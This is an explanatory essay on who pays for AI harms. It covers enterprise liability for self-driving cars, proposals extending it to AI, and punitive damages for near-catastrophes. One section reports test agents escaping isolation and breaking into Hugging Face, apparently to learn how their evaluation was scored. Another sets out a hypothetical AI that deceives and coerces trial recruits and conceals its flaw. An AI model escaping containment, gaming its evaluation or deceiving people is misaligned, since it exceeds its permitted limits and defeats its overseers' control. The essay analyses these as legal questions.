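# Kenneth Abraham's Enterprise Liability Model and the Debate over Who Pays for AI Harms

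## Abraham and Rabin's proposal for automated vehicles

Under tort law, people injured in road accidents usually claim compensation from a driver, because drivers' mistakes cause most crashes. A self-driving car has no driver to claim against. In 2019 two American law professors, Kenneth S. Abraham and Robert L. Rabin, proposed that once such cars are common, their manufacturers should pay into a national fund. The fund would compensate people the cars injure, even if nobody was careless and the car had no defect. They named the scheme Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER). Scholars have since asked how far the same approach could apply to other AI systems, which also raise the question of who should pay when software controls the thing that causes harm.

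Abraham teaches torts and insurance law at the University of Virginia and has worked as consulting counsel and expert witness in large insurance disputes. Rabin has taught at Stanford since 1970. In a Stanford Law School interview, *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets* (2023), he counts tobacco disease, asbestos and the September 11 attacks among the episodes that tested the limits of tort law in his time. Abraham and Rabin's *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019) sets out the scheme in some forty-five pages of the *Virginia Law Review* (volume 105, from page 127). They devote much of it to administrative detail because they think a policy makes sense only if it is workable, and that nobody can tell whether it is workable without knowing how it would run.

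### What the victim has to prove

Take one accident. On a bright afternoon a car hits a pedestrian who is crossing the road.

If a person was driving, the victim sues for negligence. She must prove that the driver failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by looking at a phone, and that this failure caused her injury. If the driver was careful but couldn't see her because of the low sun, she recovers nothing.

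If a car driven by software hits someone because its sensors failed to distinguish her from the sky, her claim falls under product liability, the rules that make a producer liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. If the factory wired a sensor wrongly, so that this car differs from others of its model, she has a manufacturing defect claim. Liability is then strict, which means she must prove the defect but not that the factory was careless. If every car of the model would have hit her, she must show a design defect, which in US law often means proving that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. This is much more like an inquiry into fault. In an interview with the University of Virginia School of Law, Abraham said that a claim involving an autonomous driving system depends on proving that something was wrong with the software, which is difficult and sometimes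 expensive.

Enterprise liability is more a principle than a rule of proof. It holds that a business should bear the accident costs its activity produces. In *Some Thoughts on the Ideology of Enterprise Liability*, Rabin (1996) adopts a definition from the legal scholar George Priest, which rests on the claims that a business can spread the cost of accidents more widely than their victims can and that it is usually better placed to respond to the safety incentives liability creates. A court can use those claims to justify a demanding negligence rule as well as a strict one. Applied fully, though, the principle would require the pedestrian to prove only that the car's operation injured her and what her losses were, and MER comes close to that.

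### Why "defect" stops being a workable test

Abraham and Rabin had earlier thought the law needed a limit on manufacturers' liability. They had worked with Paul Weiler of Harvard on a large study of personal injury law for the American Law Institute, and in a follow-up, *Enterprise Responsibility for Personal Injury* (1993), the three defended the reasonable-alternative-design test as that limit. An injury on its own, they wrote, is "an inadequate marker for assigning responsibility". Under the test, a carmaker would not have to pay for burns from a ruptured fuel tank if every other place to put the tank would have been more dangerous.

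Abraham and Rabin's case for dropping the design defect test a quarter of a century later applies only to highly automated vehicles, and it rests on the difficulty of comparing their designs. A court needs an alternative design for comparison before it can call a design unreasonable. Abraham and Rabin expect driving software to become largely uniform across the industry, which would leave few rival designs to compare. They also expect it to rely increasingly on machine learning, so that data from the road keeps revising the driving instructions. The plaintiff's expert would then have to identify an alternative to software that keeps changing and show that the alternative was feasible at the relevant time, and trade secrets might make this harder. Some US states also let a plaintiff show that a product was less safe than consumers expect, but courts tend not to allow this for technically complex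 products. If software caused nearly every remaining injury, almost no victims could rely on that test.

Abraham and Rabin's other argument is about cost. Once most cars no longer had drivers, disputes about blame would give way to disputes about engineering, each with its own experts. The legal system for car accidents was already expensive, and Abraham and Rabin cite a 1987 RAND study in which the two sides' legal fees accounted for forty-five cents of every dollar spent on auto cases.

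The argument is a forecast. When Abraham and Rabin wrote, even Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but hand control back to a person when they reach their limits, were not yet on sale, so the two had no series of failed lawsuits to cite. They concede that existing doctrine can in principle handle Level 3 accidents, if awkwardly, and they allow in a footnote that black-box recorders might make some causes easier to find. When Stanford Law School asked Rabin in 2023 whether better data would simplify matters, he said it would do the opposite, because the hard question is whether a better design existed. The point about uniform software also depends on the industry converging. As long as two firms with different systems drive the same streets, a plaintiff can compare one system with the other. The point about machine learning does not depend on convergence and seems stronger.

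### Why the manufacturer

Compensation that doesn't require proof of a defect still has to be funded, and vehicle owners could fund it. Many US states already use some first-party insurance for car injuries, which covers the policyholder's own losses, while liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to others. Abraham and Rabin reject first-party insurance for automated vehicles because the people inside have no control over how the vehicle drives. Charging owners more would improve safety only indirectly. Buyers would have to compare insurance quotes for different models, and manufacturers would have to work out how much of any lost sales was due to the quotes and redesign their vehicles accordingly.

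The manufacturer controls the design or buys it from a supplier. If it pays for every injury, it can weigh the cost of an extra safety feature against the compensation that the feature would save. It also has a reason to study accidents that nobody can yet prevent. Under negligence or a design-defect test, a firm that has met the standard owes nothing for the accidents that remain, so research that would eliminate them does not reduce its liability. Abraham and Rabin illustrate this with vehicle-to-vehicle communication. If car A's system works but car B's fails, and A's passengers are hurt, the maker of A still pays for their injuries under MER. This gives it a motive to find ways of coping with failures in other cars' equipment.

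MER would also include the cost of injuries in the vehicle's price. Suppose a model designed as well as possible still causes injuries averaging a hypothetical $600 over each vehicle's life. Under a fault standard, the victims bear that $600 and the sticker price excludes it. Under MER, the manufacturer pays it and passes it on to buyers. People who value the car at less than its full cost don't buy it, so fewer cars are sold and fewer accidents happen. Economists of law call this the activity-level effect, because strict liability affects how much of a risky activity people do as well as how carefully they do it. Abraham and Rabin take the point from Steven Shavell's 1980 article comparing strict liability with negligence.

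Manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER) might raise the price of automated cars enough to keep some people in conventional ones, which are supposed to be more dangerous. An automated car would carry the cost of nearly all the injuries it is involved in, while a conventional car carries only the cost of its driver's negligence. Abraham and Rabin expect liability to do little to hold the technology back, because it promises such large gains in safety and profit and because MER costs should be steadier and easier to predict than product liability verdicts. Abraham added in the University of Virginia School of Law interview that drivers would save a good deal on liability insurance. These arguments are plausible, but Abraham and Rabin do not estimate how much the assessments would add to the price of a car. They do suggest a tax credit in the early years to offset the part of the price that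 goes to compensating people in conventional cars.

### How the scheme would run

MER is modeled on workers' compensation. A little over a century ago, American employers took on strict financial responsibility for injuries at work, and employees gave up the right to sue them in tort. MER would apply the same exchange to manufacturers and accident victims.

Congress would enact the proposal as a single federal statute overriding state law, since the same car carries the same risks in every state. It would take effect when about 25 percent of registered vehicles were at Level 4 or 5, the top levels of the automation scale kept by the engineering body SAE International. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without human backup in certain places and conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle can do so wherever a person could drive. Level 3 vehicles are excluded because each crash would require deciding whether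 the car or the person taking over had failed. Ordinary tort law would apply until the threshold is reached, because Abraham and Rabin think it would be unfair, and politically difficult, to put a new industry under a different regime while conventional cars cause most of the injuries. They also rejected letting manufacturers opt in early, fearing that a firm facing many suits over one bad feature would join to save on tort costs instead of fixing the feature.

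They call the 25 percent figure a placeholder. One forecast they cite put the share of highly automated vehicles in 2045 at 24.8 to 87.2 percent, so on the low estimate MER would not have begun by 2045. In 2023 Rabin described the proposal as theoretical for the time being.

Once active, MER would cover bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of a highly automated vehicle. Occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and other bystanders could all claim. Injuries caused by the owner's own negligence, such as a failure to install software updates, would not be covered, but the fund would have to prove that negligence. If two automated vehicles injured a bystander, the bystander would choose which one to claim against, and the manufacturers would not share the cost, on the theory that these costs even out across cases.

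MER would be an exclusive remedy, meaning that a victim who is entitled to it may not also sue in tort for the same injury. This holds even where the old law would have given an easy win, as when the brakes fail. Otherwise, Abraham and Rabin argue, every crash could produce a fight over whether the autonomous system or some ordinary part was to blame, with each side choosing whichever regime paid it better. They keep some exceptions:

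- Victims could still seek punitive damages, where state law allows them, for egregious misconduct by a manufacturer or parts maker.
- They could sue outside wrongdoers in the ordinary way, such as a hacker, a vandal who drops something from an overpass, or whoever is responsible for a badly designed highway.
- If the owner has modified the vehicle and the modification causes the accident, MER does not pay.

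Makers of component parts would neither contribute to the fund nor face ordinary tort suits. (David Vladeck's earlier proposal, "common enterprise liability", would have made them jointly liable with the carmaker.) Their incentive to take care would come from contracts. In *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Bloomberg Law, 2018), a short version of the argument for practitioners, Abraham and Rabin expect manufacturers to demand indemnities from suppliers, so that the firm that made a bad part bears the resulting cost.

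The fund would not cover property damage, because most people already insure their cars and homes. Manufacturers would finance it through assessments based at first on market share and later, once there were enough data, on the frequency and size of claims involving each firm's vehicles. The second stage matters because, while assessments follow market share, a firm that makes its cars safer shares the savings with all its competitors, which weakens the incentives described above. Claims would go through the vehicle owner's existing insurer, which would earn a commission for handling them, and an administrative judge in each state would settle disputes.

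At first, most collisions involving automated vehicles would also involve a conventional car. If a quarter of vehicles were highly automated and all vehicles collided equally often and at random, about 6 in every 100 two-car crashes would be between two automated vehicles, and about 38 would involve one of each. For people hurt in the conventional car, Abraham and Rabin consider keeping tort law, letting them claim from MER, or requiring them to carry their own first-party insurance. In the Bloomberg Law version, they prefer either of the last two to tort. People hurt in the automated vehicle would claim from MER and, in Abraham and Rabin's preferred version, lose the right to sue a negligent driver in the other car.

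### What a victim would receive

The fund would pay medical expenses without limit, minus copayments of perhaps $25 per office visit and a share of hospital bills capped at around $1,000. It would replace lost wages up to $1 million, indexed for inflation, and pay up to $500,000 for specified permanent or long-term injuries, according to a schedule. Heirs of someone killed would receive up to $1 million, depending on their age and relationship to the victim.

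For example, the pedestrian might have $300,000 in medical bills, $1.4 million in lost wages and a permanent injury worth $200,000 under the schedule.

| Loss | Amount | MER pays | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bills | $300,000 | about $300,000 | small copayments |
| Lost wages | $1,400,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Scheduled injury | $200,000 | $200,000 | none |
| Total | $1,900,000 | about $1,500,000 | about $400,000 |

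She is $400,000 short and cannot sue the manufacturer for the difference. But a successful lawsuit might have left her with less. Abraham and colleagues put the usual contingent fee at thirty to forty percent of the award, so she would have kept between $1.14 million and $1.33 million of a full $1.9 million verdict, and she would have had to prove a defect to win it. However, a jury might have valued her pain and suffering well above the schedule.

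The wage cap is the most awkward part of the design. In 1993 Abraham and Rabin strongly opposed caps on total awards and on pain and suffering, because the savings come at the expense of the most severely disabled. In 2019 they admit that a young worker with a permanent disability could easily lose more than $1 million in earnings, and that few Americans carry private insurance against that. But they argue that every buyer funds the scheme through the price of a car, so a higher limit would make low earners subsidise payments for high earners' lost wages. To reduce uncovered losses, buyers could pay extra for cover up to, say, $10 million, which would also protect anyone their vehicle injures. If the owner of the car that hit the pedestrian had bought this cover, it would pay the wages she loses above the cap.

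They also changed their minds about who pays first. The 1993 article proposed that health and disability insurance pay before tort damages. MER pays first and reimburses the other insurers, because a manufacturer has no reason to prevent costs that a health insurer covers.

### Bublick's objections

Ellen Bublick reviewed a draft of the proposal in July 2018 for Jotwell, an online journal of short reviews of legal scholarship. She admired its practicality and thought policymakers should engage with it, but she was struck by how little of it depended on automated cars. The reasons given for MER are those Rabin had set out in 1996, drawing on Priest, for enterprise liability over products in general. She suggested that if a radically new technology really called for new law, that law might look stranger than MER. For example, cars might transmit records of near-accidents and update federal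 safety standards directly, or the law might impose fines for each design error, such as running a red light, instead of requiring payment for each injury.

The idea's age is no argument against it, and Bublick does not say it is, but the old problem of where liability should stop remains. Keating (2017), in *Products Liability As Enterprise Liability*, quotes Priest's complaint that the theory's premises contain no "conceptual limit to manufacturer liability". Rabin observed in 1996 that, in practice, the requirement of a "defect" limited liability. That requirement is why the maker of a carving knife does not pay for ordinary kitchen accidents, and MER removes it.

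Bublick's other objection is that cars are only one of several causes of accidents. Automation may eliminate driver error, but rain, snow and road design will still cause accidents. New causes will arise as cars come to depend on networks and on equipment in the road, which can break or be stolen for its metal. Bublick questions why the manufacturer should be liable for all of these.

Abraham and Rabin's proposal covers injuries "arising out of" an automated vehicle's operation, which they read as requiring a sufficient causal link between the operation and the injury. A pedestrian who steps in front of an automated car, or a cyclist who rides into the back of one as it stops properly, would receive no compensation. They suggest the same treatment when a drunk driver in a conventional car hits an automated one that is barely moving. Under the version in the published article, claimants could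 sue over highway design and digital infrastructure, although government immunity may defeat some of those suits.

These exclusions bring back some of the inquiry into conduct that the scheme was meant to remove. Deciding whether a pedestrian was "so substantially responsible" for the crash that it did not arise out of the car's operation requires looking at how she behaved and what the car could have done about it. Abraham and Rabin also say that automated cars perhaps should be able to avoid people who run into the street, which makes this exclusion harder to apply, though they expect such cases to be rare. They say very little about weather beyond a footnote on owners whose vehicles go out despite a hurricane alert, where they think the outcome would probably depend on whether the manufacturer's warnings were adequate. An ordinary skid on ice seems to arise out of the vehicle's operation,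 so the manufacturer would presumably pay, and the justification would have to be that its software could have slowed the car or kept it parked.

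## The case for liability without fault for AI developers

A scheme that drops the defect requirement needs some other limit, or a manufacturer could have to pay for any accident in which its product played a part. Kyle Logue, who teaches torts and insurance at the University of Michigan, proposes a limit in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026). He would make manufacturers and deployers of AI systems pay for all physical injuries arising out of the systems' use, whether or not anyone was at fault. This would cover autonomous vehicles, medical AI and robots, but not AI that gives financial or legal advice. Logue uses three conditions to determine which AI is covered.

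The enterprise must be what Abraham calls the cheapest deterrable cost avoider, meaning that it can reduce the risk at a lower cost than anyone else and will do so if the law makes it pay. For example, a company that sells a diagnostic system can retrain it after a run of missed tumors, while a patient can do very little.

Consumers must be "systematically undeterrable", meaning that bearing the losses themselves would not lead them to choose safer products. Logue attributes this to cognitive biases and the way people insure themselves. Health and disability insurers don't adjust their premiums for the AI products a customer uses. Someone who relies on an error-prone diagnostic app pays the same premium as someone who avoids it, and the insurer's other customers share the cost when the app misleads her.

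The risk that remains after sensible precautions must also be insurable, which in practice means that injuries are roughly independent of one another. Suppose a million people use a medical AI system, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an injury costing $500,000. About 100 of them will be hurt each year, and in most years between 80 and 120. The company can cover the claims by adding about $50 to each user's annual price and keeping a modest reserve.

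Suppose a million people each hold $100,000 in shares on an AI system's advice, and the market falls by 30 percent. They lose $30 billion at the same time, and there are no unharmed clients whose payments could cover the loss. Better advice might not have prevented it. Enterprise liability would make the advisory firm insure its clients against market declines, so Logue rejects it here. He would still hold the firm to a heightened duty of care and a fiduciary's duty of loyalty. He would also make it strictly liable for failures of execution, which would presumably include selling 1,000 shares when the client ordered 100.

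The insurability condition may exclude some physical injuries too. If driving software becomes as uniform as Abraham and Rabin expect, one bad update could injure people in thousands of cars in the same week. Logue treats the remaining risk of physical harm from AI as idiosyncratic. That seems right for a missed tumor but less so for a flaw in a model that millions of people use. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) also objects on insurance grounds, arguing that mainstream tort theory is biased toward strict enterprise liability.

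The federal statute Logue sketches follows the same workers' compensation model as MER, with scheduled benefits and an exclusive remedy. Unlike MER, it covers more than vehicles and requires deployers as well as manufacturers to pay.

Logue had worked out a version for cars in a 2019 article published by the Cato Institute. Carmakers would have paid for injuries and property damage from every new vehicle, whether a person or a computer was driving. This answers the worry that MER's costs would keep some people in conventional cars. If the price of both kinds of car includes the full cost of their accidents, the safer kind becomes relatively cheaper. A statute for AI alone would lose this advantage. If the maker of a diagnostic system paid for every injury it caused, and a human doctor paid only for injuries caused by carelessness, a hospital might keep the doctor even where the system made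 fewer mistakes. However, Logue says his three conditions are not specific to AI, so he could extend the rule to the doctor's services.

In 2019 Abraham also cautioned that the safety benefits were theoretical, and that designing a real program would require research into whether they would appear in practice. His earlier plan would probably have paid victims only for economic losses, while the 2026 statute adds scheduled payments for other kinds of harm. He thinks that even without legislation, courts could use the three conditions to move toward enterprise liability in some areas and resist it in others.

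### Which firm is the manufacturer

A car usually has one obvious manufacturer, but many AI products don't. For example, a large developer might train a general-purpose model, a start-up might build it into an app that recommends drug doses, and a hospital might give the app to its nurses. If the app recommends the wrong dose and a patient is badly hurt, the cause might be the model, the start-up's instructions to it, or the way the hospital used it.

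MER would make one firm responsible for paying. By analogy with the carmaker, that would be the start-up, and the developer would be exempt, like a parts supplier. Abraham and Rabin would let the two firms divide the cost by contract. Logue took the same view of the car industry's supply chain in 2019, but added that courts should enforce such contracts only if they do not leave the costs with a firm that cannot pay.

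David Vladeck's common enterprise liability would instead make all the contributing firms jointly liable. The patient could collect the whole award from any of them without showing whose contribution failed. Benny Chan's *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) applies the idea to medicine, where physicians and health care organizations owe separate but related duties over the technology they use and dividing responsibility among them is especially hard.

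If contracts worked perfectly, the choice would make little difference, because the firms would pass the cost to whichever of them could reduce it. But a carmaker can often dictate terms to its suppliers, while a start-up that rents a model from a frontier developer usually can't dictate terms to the developer. Suppose the patient's loss is $1 million, the start-up has $200,000, and the developer gave no indemnity. MER's fund could still pay the patient, since every manufacturer contributes to it. But the other contributors would bear most of the cost, and the developer would bear none, even though it may be the only firm able to fix the model.

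Some AI contracts include indemnities. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed uncapped indemnities in its filing to sell shares to the public. Contracts are a weaker way to allocate losses when a developer publishes its model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, because anyone can then download and alter the model without negotiating with the developer.

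Joint liability therefore seems better suited to AI than MER's single payer, though it has drawbacks. Victims would tend to pursue the richest firm, and a deployer that expected the developer to pay would have less reason to test its product. Logue's formula of "manufacturers and deployers" keeps both exposed to liability, and European law also lets victims claim against the makers of defective components.

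### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Under its terms, MER would pay nothing for this, because it covers bodily injury and the harm was to a company's computer systems. Logue's statute would pay nothing either. Adding computer intrusions to the covered harms would not be enough, because MER recovers its costs through the price of each vehicle, and a model still in testing has no buyers. Businesses can insure against hacking, as car owners do against property damage, but the victim's premiums would then cover the loss, and the developer would have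 little financial reason to prevent the next loss.

Plaintiffs have turned to existing law instead. On September 29 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. LASST relies on California's computer crime law and on a provision in force since January 2026, which stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). The provision removes one defense but does not create strict liability, so LASST still has to prove a violation of the computer crime law, which refers to accessing a system "knowingly and without permission".

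California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader suit on November 16. He alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, a claim normally used against conduct that endangers the community. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI officials told his office of more than 80 losses of control during testing, and that the company ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. He wants the court to order changes, restore money that people and organizations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging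 Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta's office objects to making the public "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. A supporter of enterprise liability could make the same objection, but the suit itself depends on what OpenAI knew and failed to do. OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That reply might help OpenAI under a negligence standard, because courts often look at what others in an industry do, but it would be irrelevant under strict liability.

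A win for California would show that law based on a company's conduct can deal with a serious AI incident. But a state has advantages that most victims lack. Bonta could issue subpoenas, though he complains that OpenAI answered even those with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI points out that it published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one. A private plaintiff facing a less forthcoming developer might have neither subpoenas nor reports to start from, which is a practical reason for not requiring proof of fault.

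### Accidents that reveal a larger risk

Some possible harms from AI are so large that no company could pay for them under any liability rule. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI governance, addresses this problem in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay he wrote while California was debating an AI safety bill in 2024. He proposes strict liability for harm caused by advanced AI, and punitive damages for accidents that could easily have been much worse.

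Weil bases strict liability on an old common law category, abnormally dangerous activities, which includes blasting with dynamite. He treats keeping a tiger the same way. Such activities are uncommon and create large risks for others even when done carefully. Anyone who engages in one must pay for all the foreseeable harm that comes from the danger. Weil thinks courts can and should treat creating powerful AI systems that nobody understands as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would not require a statute or a fund. A court might hesitate to call the activity uncommon because people now use AI everywhere, but only a few companies train the most advanced models.

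Weil argues that courts apply negligence too narrowly. If someone runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or should have made the trip. Similarly, a developer that carries out all the standard safety tests would probably escape liability if a criminal got around its safeguards and ran a huge online scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. The court would not examine the decision to train and release the model. Abraham and Rabin make a similar point about how many cars are sold, but Weil applies it to whether a company should build or release a system at all.

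Anthropic told California lawmakers that it favored deterrence over pre-harm enforcement. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices and that shortfall contributed to the catastrophe. Weil replies that safety is an unsolved technical problem, so best practices may not be good enough and the responsible choice may be to wait.

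His other reply is that liability after a catastrophe comes too late. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and the company has no financial reason to care about losses beyond that point. In *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, Zeballos-Roig reports the company's warning that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover such an incident. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits suing Anthropic and other developers say a November amendment to Anthropic's filing goes further, warning that the entire insurance industry may be unable to take on the risk.

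Weil would make developers pay for these risks in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. He imagines an AI system that is running a clinical trial and cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those people. But the accident also shows that the system will deceive and coerce people against its developer's wishes, and a more capable system with the same flaw might hide it until it could do far more damage. Weil would add punitive damages for that risk.

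An example with invented numbers shows how a court might set the amount. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of an accident whose victims the developer can compensate, and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 trillion × 0.000001, or $10 million. No court could collect $10 trillion after the catastrophe, so a court has to charge the developer for that risk when the smaller accident happens. Since that accident follows only one release in a hundred, the punitive award must be $10 million ÷ 0.01, or $1 billion.

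Suppose a $3 million safety measure would halve the chance of the catastrophe, and the developer is worth $500 billion, which is the most it can lose. Without punitive damages, the measure reduces expected losses by only $250,000, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. With punitive damages, the award falls to $500 million if the court recognizes the lower risk. This cuts the company's expected payment from $10 million to $5 million, a saving that exceeds the cost of the measure.

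The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the true chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000, the award should be $10 billion. Weil admits that courts would need better ways to estimate such risks and wants safety researchers to develop them. The US Constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be lawful. If the clinical trial victims lost $10 million, a $1 billion award would be 100 times their loss.

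The method also requires small accidents to be much more common than catastrophes. Weil says that if there are 1,000 such warnings for each catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. The events of 2026 suggest that warnings may be plentiful. The nonprofits' complaint refers to reports that developers were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar incidents. But many of these may never lead to a damages award, and an AI system that successfully concealed its aims would give no warning.

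Weil would base punitive damages on the size of the risk, whereas MER reserves them for egregious misconduct, and its capped benefits would be the same however alarming the accident was. Abraham and Rabin want manufacturers to be able to predict their costs, while Weil wants developers to fear rare disasters enough to prevent them.

### The nuclear precedent and its limits

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 already provides a scheme for nuclear power, an industry whose worst accidents would exceed ordinary insurance. The plant operator's insurance pays for an accident even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. Lawyers call this channeling, and it resembles MER's choice of a single payer. Each operator buys private insurance, and if the damage exceeds that coverage, all the operators contribute to a common pool. The Act also caps the total payout, while MER limits only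 the payment to each victim.

Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. If the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, a cap removes the incentive to prevent the largest ones. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they do not have to rely on liability, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would guarantee the safety of frontier AI.

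An uncapped pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety practices, but it would spread the risk across very few firms. The nonprofits' complaint names five companies, and each would owe $2 trillion if they split the illustrative $10 trillion loss equally.

Weil himself lists problems that liability cannot solve. Companies will still do too little safety research, because their competitors share the benefits. Nobody could sue over the spread of misinformation, and developers might move to countries with weaker rules. He is more confident that liability would not hold back useful AI, because the expected payments would slow a product only when its risks approached its benefits.

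That confidence assumes that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits. A safer car also protects pedestrians and other drivers, who pay nothing for it. A manufacturer that pays for every injury its cars cause gets no credit for the injuries they prevent. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, proposed easing liability for safer vehicles while tightening it for AI agents. Abraham and Rabin, by contrast, would have car manufacturers pay for more injuries.

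## The case for keeping fault and defect, and Abraham's later view

In 2026 Abraham returned to AI liability in a paper with Catherine Sharkey, a product liability scholar at New York University. *Untangling AI Liability*, due in the *California Law Review* in 2027, argues that courts can resolve many AI injury claims with existing tort law, or with small changes to it.

Abraham and Sharkey mainly address the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can look inside a modern AI system and say exactly why it did what it did. Many scholars have concluded that victims will therefore rarely be able to prove fault or a defect. Abraham and Sharkey argue that negligence and design-defect tests judge the company's conduct or its design, so they don't require looking inside the system. They say these tests, and torts such as defamation and invasion of privacy, work wherever liability depends on the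 outcome rather than on a state of mind or how the system reached its decision.

The lawyer for the pedestrian whom a car failed to distinguish from the sky can argue negligence or a design defect without knowing which of the model's billions of numbers produced the error. In a negligence claim, the lawyer can ask whether the company tested the car in low sun and what it did with the results. In a design-defect claim, an engineer can testify that a second type of sensor would have detected her at a modest cost. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, had already recommended product liability because it focuses on the product rather than the developer's often opaque practices. She also pointed out that few courts insist on a reasonable alternative design. Most weigh a design's risks against its benefits more loosely, which eases the problem Abraham and Rabin saw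 in finding a rival design for comparison.

Opacity still matters in claims that turn on state of mind. A politician who sues over a chatbot's false statement, for example, must prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Causation can be difficult too. If the pedestrian shows that the company skipped its low-sun tests, she must also show that the tests would have led to a fix that saved her. In an interview summarized by the law firm Ballard Spahr in *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026), Mark Geistfeld compared such problems to litigation over drugs and toxic substances, where courts already decide causation on probabilities. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more doubtful that negligence and design-defect law can govern cases in which nobody can identify a fault. It treats strict liability as a viable alternative but acknowledges that tort law has mostly not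 adopted it.

The early cases give Abraham and Sharkey some support. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes a July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions involving AI, in which judges relied mainly on existing doctrine. But a judge can apply existing doctrine and still deny the victim compensation. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, a Florida federal court refused in 2025 to dismiss the case. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites the order as early evidence that plaintiffs in such cases can find enough proof to reach a jury. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury.

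### Different rules for different uses

Abraham and Sharkey think opacity is a smaller problem than choosing between one rule for all AI and several. They would let how the AI is used and the type of harm determine whether negligence, product liability, strict liability or a legislative scheme applies. They reject treating all AI as a product, treating all of it as a service subject to negligence, and giving all of it an immunity like the one Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives websites for what their users post. In their view, each of these approaches would be unworkable more often than not.

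They acknowledge a difficulty with this. Over centuries, the common law of torts has moved from many special rules toward a nearly uniform standard of care, and they say the critical question is whether courts can now apply several rules to what looks like one subject. A pending suit against xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, illustrates the work involved. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, reports that the plaintiff alleges Grok altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. Her complaint over these images combines strict product liability, negligence, public nuisance, emotional distress and privacy claims.

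General-purpose models make the sorting harder. The same assistant might suggest a drug dose, write code and draft a libelous letter, and each side would argue for the category that favored it. MER would avoid this kind of dispute over cars because it would be the exclusive remedy. A system with several rules for AI would need a comparable way to decide cheaply which rule applies.

### Whether Abraham changed his mind

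In 2019 Abraham and Rabin argued that litigation over defects would become an anachronism once automated vehicles were common. In 2026 Abraham and Sharkey named self-driving cars among the cases that conventional tort law can handle. Ramakrishnan lists the 2019 article among proposals to displace negligence and the 2026 article among the exceptions to scholars' general tendency to overlook it.

Judging from the articles, the two positions are compatible on most points, although Abraham has not given this explanation himself. Abraham and Rabin kept ordinary tort law for the years before highly automated vehicles became common. Abraham and Sharkey describe today's self-driving cases as "first-generation", which places them in that earlier period. The 2019 proposal also applied only to vehicles, not to all AI. The 2026 list of possible regimes includes schemes created by legislatures, so a fund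 for automated vehicles could still be one of them.

Abraham's earlier and later views of the design-defect test are harder to reconcile. In 2019 he and Rabin argued that the test needed replacing, but in 2026 he recommends it as one of his tools. Their case against it rested mainly on scarce rival designs, changing software and costly experts, which would be problems even if a car company's software were perfectly legible. He may now think these difficulties less serious, or he may still expect them to arrive later, when automated cars fill the roads.

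Sharkey's position also seems to have narrowed. In 2024 she argued that AI's potential to cause harm on a massive scale justifies classifying it as a product. The joint article accepts product liability for some AI but rejects it as a general rule.

### Whether insurers will pay

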